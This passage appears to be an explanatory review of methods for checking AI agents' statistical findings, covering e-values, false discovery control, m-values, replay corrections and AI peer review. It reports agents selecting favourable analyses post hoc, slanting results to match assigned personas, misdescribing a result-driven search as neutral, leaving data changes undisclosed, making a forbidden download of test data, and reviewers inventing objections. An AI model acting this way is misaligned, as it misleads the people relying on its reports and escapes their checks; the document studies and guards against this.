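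POPPER, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, uses e-values to test broad hypotheses with a series of small experiments. One agent proposes an experiment after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. A second model checks that the experiment is relevant, and another agent carries it out and reports a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value with

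e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = ½, this is 1/(2√p). The system multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, for a false-positive rate of at most 10%. For a 5% rate, it would need 20.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first experiment gave p = 1, which cut the running total from 1 to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which multiplied the total by 5.3, to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the later total implies that POPPER counted it as p = 1. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the total to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

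The researchers shuffled the columns of their datasets to remove any effects, and measured how often each method still accepted a hypothesis. The target was 10%:

| Method | Six mixed domains | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's method instead | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

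Fisher's method assumes independent p-values and doesn't account for stopping early. The relevance check matters because an experiment can find a real effect that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. For example, higher ZAP70 activity in one tissue than another is, on its own, weak evidence about interleukin-2.

Converting a bad p-value to an e-value doesn't correct it. With the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER wrongly accepted 78% of the interleukin-2 hypotheses. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of the POPPER failures that the researchers examined (36%). A reviewer still has to check the tests behind any e-value in a report.

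E-values also require strong evidence. With POPPER's formula, a single test needs p = 0.0025 or lower to reach an e-value of 10, and variant C's p = 0.03 converts to only 2.9. An agent using e-values can keep testing one hypothesis, but it still has to count how many hypotheses it follows. If it follows 40 and reports the one with the largest e-value, it needs a correction for 40.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies agents that propose and test many claims about how another model behaves, such as "it usually draws orange cats when asked for a cat in a kitchen". With existing methods that used no correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. Testing each claim on new outputs and applying a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target,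 but the agents found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries.

For K hypotheses and a 10% target, this correction accepts the k largest e-values if the smallest of them is at least 10K/k. With 40 hypotheses, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 400, and two findings need at least 200 each. The agent normally has to fix K, or an upper limit for it, before it starts. Otherwise it could stop proposing hypotheses when its results happened to look good, which would keep K small and the threshold low.

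Madras and colleagues also propose DISCO, a method that lets the agent use the number of hypotheses it actually tested. This requires the agent to stop testing a hypothesis once its e-value passes a preset level or after a preset number of rounds. While choosing what to test next, the agent sees only which broad band each e-value falls into, not the model's outputs. In their experiments, DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

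## Measuring how far the choice of analysis drove the result

New data give the best test of a finding that somebody picked out, but often nobody can collect any, as with a survey from 1996. When only the original data are available, a finding can pass every check described so far and still be due to the way the agent chose to analyse them.

Suppose an agent reports that variant C gained 3.8 points over the baseline across all ten benchmarks (p = 0.01). The agent counted an answer as honest only if its grade was 6 or higher, and it left out questions that either model refused to answer. Both choices are reasonable, and the report mentions them. The numbers match the files, the result could have gone the other way, and the report contains only one comparison. But with the developer's usual cut-off of 5 and refusals included, the gain is 1.1 points.

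A reviewer who studies only the reported analysis will find nothing wrong with it. Two methods can now help. The m-value addresses what other reasonable analyses give on the same data, and the replay correction addresses whether the agent would have chosen this analysis if the data had looked different.

### Many agents, one dataset

Reasonable analysts disagree even when nobody is slanting the result. In one study, 29 teams of researchers tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't.

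Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with agents, using the football data, a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running US election survey. For each dataset they fixed both the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree merely by measuring different things. Four models analysed the data under five prompts. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third described it as probably true. The fourth told the agent to search for the most supportive analysis it could defend, and the fifth gave the same instruction more forcefully.

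On the election data, even analyses that passed an audit differed on the direction of the effect. The agents used different control variables, regression types and standard errors, and pooled the survey years differently. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most forceful prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely had a modest effect.

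The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each run's full transcript and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. It rejected 57% of the runs under the most forceful prompt and 23% under the neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between prompts but didn't close it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analyst models, all of which are now old, and its own runs failed the audit least often (18%, against 26% to 48% for the others). Those runs may have been better, or the auditor may have been lenient with them.

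In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found a similar pattern with 150 agents and one dataset. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices that human analysts make, though over a narrower range, and AI peer review barely reduced the spread. Gao and Xiao then had agents reanalyse ten published management studies in many different ways, producing 1,755 estimates for tens of dollars per paper. Some of the published conclusions held in every analysis that passed the validity assessment, while others depended on a choice that the original paper had never discussed.

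### Opposed beliefs, opposed findings

Miao and colleagues tested whether an agent will slant its analysis without being told to search for a result. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects attitudes towards welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, each a short description of a scientist's beliefs to put in the agent's prompt. Both personas ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

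Twenty agents took each persona on each question, producing 160 reports. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. The prompt pushed the agents a little harder than a bare statement of belief would have, because it included an instruction to "recall your perspective" at the start of every round.

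On immigration, the effect was the change in the probability of supporting a government programme for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Agents with the pro-immigration persona reported effects 0.020 higher on average than agents with the anti-immigration persona. This gap was 72% as large as the 0.028 gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams among 42 human teams who had analysed the same survey. The gaps on the other three questions also matched the personas in direction.

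Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents' results still differed by 0.008 (p = 0.000001). Since there was no real effect, this gap must have come from the agents' choices. It was less than half as large as the gap on the real data, where the agents evidently had more extreme results to choose from.

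The agents logged every model they fitted, so the researchers could see where the disagreement arose. In the first round, the two personas produced almost identical results. The gap widened from round to round as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next (exploration), and it widened again when each agent picked one model to report (selection). Both stages contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

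Two of the agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The one with the anti-immigration persona took it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. That is a respectable reason to adjust, and across all the logged analyses this adjustment made a positive result slightly less likely. Having a reason to keep looking, rather than the adjustment itself, probably favoured the second agent's persona.

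The measure of immigration mattered more. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative effects, and those that used recent migration tended to give positive ones. The odds that an agent would use recent migration were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration persona as with the anti-immigration one.

### Why review doesn't catch it

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the reports, with three people on each, and a majority of the three passed 31 (78%). The two personas' reports did not fail the AI review at significantly different rates, so a reviewer could not have attributed the disagreement to bad analysis by one side.

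The high pass rates partly reflect the task. An AI had already repaired errors in the statistical inference. The reviewers saw a summary of one analysis and had to decide whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Their instructions were not to count a choice as a mistake just because they would have chosen differently, and they saw none of the other 99 models, so they could hardly have detected selection.

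The reviews are also weak evidence that any particular report was sound. The AI agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). If the AI also passed 86% of those 40, two reviewers passing reports at random at these rates would agree about as often.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of all the analyses that somebody could reasonably have reported. Call a full set of analytic choices a path, A, and let T(A) be the result it gives on the data at hand. Let Π be the distribution of valid paths that analysts might take. For a reported result t₀, the m-value (short for "multiverse value") is

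m = 2 × min( Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀] )

where A is drawn at random from Π. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and considers other data that might have turned up. An m-value holds the data fixed and considers other analyses. The smaller of the two probabilities is the share of analyses at least as far out as the reported one on the same side, and doubling it allows for the other side, as in a two-sided p-value.

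Suppose a reviewer collects 200 valid analyses of variant C's overall gain, with different cut-offs, exclusions and statistical models. Seven of them, a share of 7/200 = 0.035, give a gain at least as large as the reported 3.8 points, so m = 0.07. The reported gain is unusual among reasonable analyses, but not among the most extreme 5%.

An m-value is an estimate. With 200 independent analyses, its 95% margin of error here is about ±0.05, so the true value could easily be below 0.05. The margin is wider if a handful of agents produced all 200, because one agent's analyses tend to resemble each other.

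To collect the analyses, Miao and colleagues use what they call the agentic bootstrap. A language model writes opposing personas and a neutral one, and several agents analyze the data under each. The researchers keep every statistical model the agents fit, including those the agents don't report, and discard any that fail a methodological review. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, 4,392 of which passed the review. The runs cost $1.68 each, or about $100 in total, and the same analyses can be reused for every claim about that question.

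The z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) from the collected analyses ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, even without the most extreme 2.5% at each end. The same data could therefore support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one, depending on the analysis. The corresponding range of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as a typical confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one report, with its confidence interval, would have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

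Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this collection and found that 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, whereas random draws from the collection would give 5%. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses and 16.7% among the agents' significant ones. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

It may be, but there are other explanations. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and these could look extreme without any selection. An AI had also checked and revised the agents' analyses, while the human analyses were left as reported. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which can easily result from a standard error that ignores the grouping of respondents by country.

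A small m-value therefore shows that a result is unusual, which is a reason to find out why. The result may still be right, since the reported analysis might be the only one that handles some problem correctly. A large m-value doesn't show that a finding is true, because all the analyses may share a flaw.

### The replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues keep the agent and its prompt fixed and vary the data. An agent that chooses an analysis for good methodological reasons should choose it about as often when the result looks weak as when it looks strong. If an agent chooses the analysis mainly when the result looks strong, the p-value is too small, and the difference in frequency shows by how much.

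The correction follows from simple probability. Let u be the reported p-value. Let a₁ be the chance that the agent picks this analysis on a dataset where it gives a p-value of u or less, and a₀ the chance that it picks it on any other dataset. Suppose there is no effect. A sound test gives a p-value of u or less with probability u, so the chance that this happens and the agent picks the analysis is u·a₁. The chance that the p-value is larger and the agent still picks the analysis is (1 − u)·a₀. Among all the occasions on which the agent reports this analysis, the share with a p-value as small as the one observed is

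corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If u = 0.02, a₁ = 0.6 and a₀ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.012 and the denominator is 0.012 + 0.098 = 0.110, so the corrected p-value is 0.11 and the finding is no longer significant. If a₁ and a₀ were equal, the p-value would stay at 0.02, however many analyses the agent had tried.

The formula can raise a p-value sharply when an agent has searched many comparisons. Variant C's gain on benchmark 7 has p = 0.03. An agent looking for the largest of 40 differences might pick that comparison 30% of the time when its p-value is 0.03 or less, but only 2% of the time otherwise. The corrected p-value would then be 0.32.

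To estimate a₁ and a₀, the reviewer needs many datasets like the original, and gets them by drawing random subsamples from it:

1. Save the code for the reported analysis and run it on each subsample, which is cheap.
2. Sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is u or less and those where it is larger.
3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, one each, with the original prompt.
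4. Have each copy commit to a description of its own analysis, and only then compare it with the original. Two analyses match if they use the same statistical model, outcome, population and null hypothesis.
5. Calculate the share of matches in each group. These are the estimates of a₁ and a₀.

The subsamples must look like real datasets. Ordinary bootstrap samples contain duplicate records, which an agent may notice, so Gunsilius and colleagues draw without replacement. They also changed the sample size stated in the documentation to match the subsample, because agents in early trials noticed the mismatch and spent time trying to resolve it.

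### Does the correction work?

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on GPT-6-Luna's analyses of their datasets without effects. They also tested it on a simple program that usually picked the smallest of six p-values, and for this program they could calculate the right answer exactly. Under the corrected test, a finding is significant only if a 95% upper bound on the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

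| Data without effects | Datasets | False positives before correction | False positives after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program choosing among six outcomes | 400 | 22% (expected from its rule) | 4.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna, simulated trials | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna, data from three published studies | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but the agent's two results are based on five and six false positives, so the underlying rates could be as high as 11% or 12%.

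In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna also rarely repeated its original analysis, picking it again on 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the unfavourable ones. With 400 replays in the unfavourable group, a₀ was therefore based on about one match on average. In 19 of the 99 trials, no replay in either group matched, so the procedure had nothing to calculate and counted the finding as not significant. This rule is safe, but in those cases a reviewer learns only that the agent's choice was hard to reproduce.

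The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the programme in the simulated trials raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. An analyst who knows the question beforehand is therefore better off choosing the analysis in advance than searching through several and correcting for the search.

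### Two published datasets

In the first application, GPT-6-Luna analysed the immigration survey for a fictional team that favoured more open immigration and wanted "the most compelling finding" for a policy brief. The agent tried six outcomes and led with support for helping the unemployed, which had "the clearest negative estimate", although this result went against the team's views. Support was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of immigrants (p = 0.012). In its log, the agent described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

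The replays contradicted that description. The agent picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but in only 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value was 0.030, with an upper bound still below 0.05, so the finding remained significant at the 5% level. One weakness is that each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries, while the method's theory assumes subsamples that are a small fraction of the data.

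The second application used a survey of 410 fast-food restaurants that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. GPT-6-Luna's analysis estimated that the increase added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). Across 3,000 replays, the model chose this analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of others. The corrected p-value was 0.043, but its upper bound was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the test.

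Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had mostly declined to choose a finding because it was statistically significant on these data, picked its original analysis in about 90% of subsamples of both kinds. That analysis's p-value of 0.041 needed no correction, even though the model had looked at about 30 results. Correcting for the number of tests would have made the finding non-significant.

### Agents' own corrections

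Agents often apply a standard multiplicity correction without being asked, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that these corrections are unreliable. On the minimum wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the same agent analysed subsamples of those data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of those replays, it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

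Reports also tend to leave the corrected p-value out of their opening. In the simulated trials without effects, three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But the opening gave the corrected p-value for only 7% to 25% of these findings, depending on the agent.

Such corrections can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine, so whether it called a given result significant could depend on whether it happened to make a correction. Thirty of the findings remained significant by its own account. A correction based on how the agent chose that analysis in data without effects would have kept 39 significant.

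### Choosing between the methods

| | m-value | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The analysis | The data |
| What stays fixed | The data | The agent and its prompt |
| What the reviewer needs | The dataset and some agents | The dataset, the original agent and its exact prompt |
| Agent runs in the published tests | 60 per question | 240 to 3,000 per finding |
| Main weakness | Depends on how the reviewer generates the other analyses | Depends on the agent choosing in the same way on smaller datasets |

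The m-value depends on the collection of analyses behind it. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extreme anti-immigration persona would make extreme negative results look more ordinary, even though the data and the reported analysis would be unchanged. The range of choices open to the agents also matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which proposes assessing analytic choices one by one across many runs, notes that Miao and colleagues' agents varied seven predefined types of choice. Bertran and colleagues gave looser instructions, and about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from their agents' analyses fell outside the researchers' categories.

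The personas may also have no effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 22 of 37 valid reports significant in the direction of the persona. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were. (They had to rebuild the data file distributed by Miao and colleagues because it assigned some respondents to the wrong country, but the faulty file gave similar results.) Alizadeh and colleagues likewise found that stated views barely affected the agents they tested.

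If personas no longer spread the analyses out, the collection will cover a narrower range of views than human experts hold, and a reasonable human analysis could get a small m-value. The m-value can also miss selection by the agent. GPT-6-Luna's finding for the policy brief had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, yet the agent was more than twice as likely to pick that analysis when it looked at least as significant as in the original run. Both can be true because similar agents gave similar answers, and all of them may have preferred significant ones.

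The replay correction doesn't need personas, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent's preference for favourable results must be about the same on a subsample as on the full dataset, and running more replays doesn't correct a mismatch. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, which rules out a single time series. The agent must describe its analysis truthfully. It must also be reasonably likely to choose the same analysis again, which may not be true if it was asked to "find something interesting".

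Replaying a prompt also works only if the user wrote it without seeing the results. If an experimenter keeps asking new questions until something is significant, replaying the last question will not reveal the earlier ones. Replays can also be expensive. At Miao and colleagues' $1.68 a run, the 640 replays used for each simulated trial would cost about $1,100, though the price depends on the model and the task.

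The m-value suits a reviewer who wants to know whether a conclusion depends on debatable choices, especially when several reports address the same question or when a person wrote the analysis. The replay correction is better when an important decision rests on one p-value from an agent, and the reviewer has the agent, the original prompt and plenty of independent cases. For the 3.8-point gain, a reviewer might start with the m-value, because the doubt is about the cut-off and the refusals. If new questions are easy to write, testing variant C on them with a fixed analysis is better than either method.

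A reviewer with a small budget can still learn a lot from about 20 neutral runs by sorting the valid estimates from lowest to highest and noting which analysis choices go with the high ones. Miao and colleagues could predict the direction of an immigration result well from the choices alone. If the gain for variant C is large only when the analysis leaves out refusals, the reviewer can set aside the p-values and decide whether a refusal should count as an honest answer.

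## Adversarial review by people and by other models

In an adversarial review, a person or model tries to show that a finding is wrong. Most reviews are less demanding, including the AI review that passed 86% of Miao and colleagues' selectively chosen analyses.

### What the reviewer receives and does

The reviewer needs the data, the code, the original request and the full trace, including the analyses the agent discarded. For each claim, the reviewer first writes down a result that would refute it, because a reviewer who starts by running many tests can usually find one that came out badly. The reviewer then runs a test that could produce the refuting result and gives a verdict of supported, refuted or unsettled.

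Suppose the agent in the invented experiment writes that "variant B is more honest than the baseline because it gives longer answers". If that is right, variant B should have little or no lead in honesty among answers of the same length. The reviewer sorts the answers into groups by length and compares the two models within each group. If the lead stays the same size, the explanation is refuted, although variant B may still be more honest. If the groups are too small to tell, the verdict is "unsettled".

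Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard for claims that come from agents' analyses of existing data, under which a result is incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable copy of each analysis and encourage reviewers to use an agent to try to refute the main claim. Researchers have long known that they should try to refute their own results, but under pressure to publish, they usually put writing the paper ahead of running another check. Fa and Culjak argue that agents can produce refutation attempts, like the analyses themselves, for almost nothing, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

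Attempting a refutation may take little computing, but somebody still has to judge whether it succeeded, and this takes care. In the vitamin D example, the agent told to find no link with depression reported a change of 0.0005 points per nanomole per litre, with a 95% interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060. The first agent's estimate, in the same units, was −0.0045, which lies inside that interval. The second analysis therefore doesn't contradict the first, even though only the first is statistically significant. A reviewer who had decided beforehand that a refutation's interval must exclude the claimed effect would have noticed this.

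New experiments are the larger cost. Fa and Culjak point out that reanalysis can't replace them, because more analysis of the same data tends to add plausible explanations, whereas a well-designed experiment eliminates some. They would treat an agent's results in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until someone runs such an experiment. This rule is hard to follow in medicine, where the experiment may be a clinical trial, but much easier in the invented experiment, where the developer can write new questions.

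### Reading the logs as well as the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the best evidence that reviewers need the trace. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a research task into a finished paper, for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and post hoc selection.

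Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both sometimes used only part of the data supplied, or made up their own, without disclosing this in the paper, though neither trained on the test data. Both also chose benchmarks poorly. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered, and The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks when it could see the best published scores.

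To test for post hoc selection, Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Researchers are supposed to save the test data for one final check, so the reversal shouldn't have affected which version the system chose. The AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked version in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It picked the bottom-ranked version in 49% of trials after the reversal, up from none. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

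The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for each pitfall in 200 projects, half of which had it. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Pitfall | Faulty projects flagged, paper alone | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, paper alone | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
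| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |

Across all four pitfalls, accuracy rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 74%. For post hoc selection, the logs and code doubled the share of faulty projects the model caught, but it raised about as many false alarms as before. For leakage, the model caught more faulty projects and raised fewer false alarms.

The leakage result is partly a product of how the test was set up. Neither system had leaked test data, so the researchers planted leaks by editing the code and logs. The papers therefore probably contained no sign of them. The researchers also had to plant cases of metric misuse. They don't list post hoc selection among the pitfalls they planted, so the figures for post hoc selection are probably a better guide to real work. The model was also told which pitfall to look for and given rules for detecting it, unlike an ordinary reviewer.

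### Audit agents

An agent's logs can be millions of lines long, so the reviewer may need another agent to search them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves a checkpoint after every step, along with audit agents that answer questions about the record. In one run, an audit agent traced some of the system's predictions to a forbidden download of test data and identified the round when it happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the round before the download, blocked the source and reran the work.

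To measure how well this works, the researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them. They altered numbers, exaggerated effects, deleted limitations or invented checks that nobody had run. They made five such sets and asked an auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged claims that really were false) with recall R (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged):

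F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the trace GPT-5.6-Sol must have flagged few of the false claims. It may have labelled many of them "uncertain", which would have been the right answer for a reader with nothing to check them against.

The score measures whether claims match the record, but a matching claim can still be wrong. The score also depends on how well organized the record is. GPT-5.6-Sol scored lower on the traces of two other research agents. In one of those traces, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped its warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate the model. The evidence was in the trace but scattered across separate experiments.

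Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper containing 36 planted errors, with the easy cases already removed. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. Those with the audit agent found 3.5 planted errors each on average, compared with 0.25 for the others.

Part of that gap comes from having an AI model at all, because the researchers barred the code-only group from using AI tools. Giving both groups a model, but only one group the checkpoints, would have shown what the record adds. Even in the better group, each person found only about a tenth of the errors on average. Of that group's 33 reported findings, 19 matched no planted error, and the study doesn't establish how many of those were real flaws in the original paper. The same team built the system and ran both tests.

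### Sceptics inside the system

Some systems build adversarial review into the analysis itself. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which agents debate which hypotheses to test, then debate the results after the experiments. In the second debate, an Optimist argues for the strong findings, a Skeptic challenges their statistical significance, and a Methodologist looks for data leakage and checks whether others could reproduce the work. Another agent then separates supported claims from unsupported ones before writing begins.

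The system's developers tested it on ten topics with and without the debates, keeping the best of three attempts at each topic. Without the debates, the average quality score fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10 (p = 0.003), and the number of papers that reached the acceptance mark of 5 fell from three to one. The drop in accepted papers could easily be due to chance. Because the developers removed both debates at once, their test can't show how much the Skeptic contributed.

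The quality score probably does not measure whether findings are true. When Liu and colleagues removed a different safeguard, which checks reported numbers against the experiment's records, accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of those five contained numbers that were not in any record.

In one case, the system produced a vacuous finding while comparing eight ways of testing a model on small datasets. A fault in the experiment gave all eight exactly the same result, zero bias. The zeros were real measurements, so they passed the number check, and the debates didn't prevent the problem either. In another run, people stepped in at a few key points and told the system to check whether the methods produced different results, a question that neither the number check nor the debates had settled. That run produced a usable comparison.

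### What gets past one reviewer, and two

Suppose 30 of 100 findings are faulty, and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones but wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. Then 9 faulty and 56 sound findings pass, so 14% (9/65) of those that pass are faulty. Suppose a second reviewer also examines all 100, and a finding passes only if neither reviewer flags it.

| Reviewers | Faulty findings that pass | Sound findings that pass | Faulty share of what passes |
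|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One | 9 | 56 | 14% |
| Two, with independent errors | 2.7 | 44.8 | 6% |
| Two, with identical errors | 9 | 56 | 14% |

The second reviewer is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. But if their errors are independent, the two reviewers together wrongly flag 25 of the 70 sound findings, up from 14 with one reviewer. Somebody has to examine the flags, because discarding everything that either reviewer flags would waste a lot of good work.

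A 70% catch rate is realistic for a strong AI reviewer, but many do worse. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best of 11 AI systems found 71 while the worst found 30. If we apply the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for post hoc selection to the same 100 findings, 28% of those that pass a review of the paper alone are still faulty, so the review has achieved almost nothing. With the logs and code, the share is 16%.

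### The same model or a different one

Running the same reviewer again adds little. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, and the repeats turned up no additional errors. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model, using 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 56 errors. A second review by the same model brought the total to 64, while a second review by GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85.

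Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors on its own. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one by each model, and the difference could be chance. A lightweight model from a third developer was no better than a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched the reviews to a Korean answer key partly by keywords, and two-thirds of Claude's reviews in that comparison were in English.

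The two models' errors were different but not independent. If they had been independent, the pair should have found about 96 errors (56 + 64 − 56 × 64/150). Finding 85 implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. If each reviewer misses a faulty finding with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss it with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

In the example with 100 findings, m is 0.3. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.3, 4.6 of the 30 faulty findings get past both reviewers. If their false alarms are equally correlated, about 9% of the findings that pass are faulty, compared with 6% for independent reviewers and 14% for identical ones.

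Song also found that having the model review its work in a fresh session was only slightly better than having it do so in the same conversation, and the difference was within the noise. A second review in the same conversation was significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

The choice of model and instructions can matter more than the number of reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. GPT-5.5 reached the study's highest rate, 81%, on the machine-learning papers with detailed instructions. Detailed instructions also raised the detection rate of the agent Claude Code by 32 percentage points in astrophysics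 and 39 in machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote scripts to check the numbers when given the detailed prompt, but only read the papers and replied when given the short one.

### Errors that nobody finds

The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration and a statement that the researchers had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out p-hacking, but no system raised this concern. Adding more models of the same kind is unlikely to help catch errors that all of them miss.

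It is better to give the reviewer a list of what the analysis must include, such as the number of comparisons, the rule for excluding data, the number of training runs and the discarded analyses. The reviewer then has to look for each item and report any that are missing.

Important steps in a review should be compulsory, because an agent may skip them otherwise. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code had access to the papers that each article cited, but its traces show that it never fetched one. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer, Skepthical, that has to read the cited papers, and it found 47% of the planted citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code with detailed instructions. On machine-learning articles it had no such advantage, perhaps because the models had already learned the literature in training. Anyone relying on a reviewing agent's verdict can check its trace to see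 whether it ran the tests.

### Invented objections

A reviewer asked to find faults may find some whether or not they exist, as Balani and Panda saw when they told a model to be brutally critical. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on papers in which they had planted nothing. For most systems, under 10% of the objections were clearly false, but objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of those were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. (These are shares of the objections raised, whereas the 20% in the worked example is a share of the sound findings.)

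Some false objections come from gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge. In Song's experiment, a keyword search classed 187 of the 1,995 unmatched objections from other developers' models as errors of this kind. In most of these, the model claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, possibly because its training data didn't include it. A model can also comment on things it hasn't seen. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two older open-weight models were given papers without their figures, and half of the reviews described the figures anyway.

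Even a modest share of false objections becomes a burden when reviewers raise many objections. The 11 systems in Litvak's test made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many will be duplicates, and some will describe real flaws in the original papers, but nobody has checked how many are wrong. A model's severity ratings are only a weak guide to which comments to read first. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other developers rated 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of their unmatched ones.

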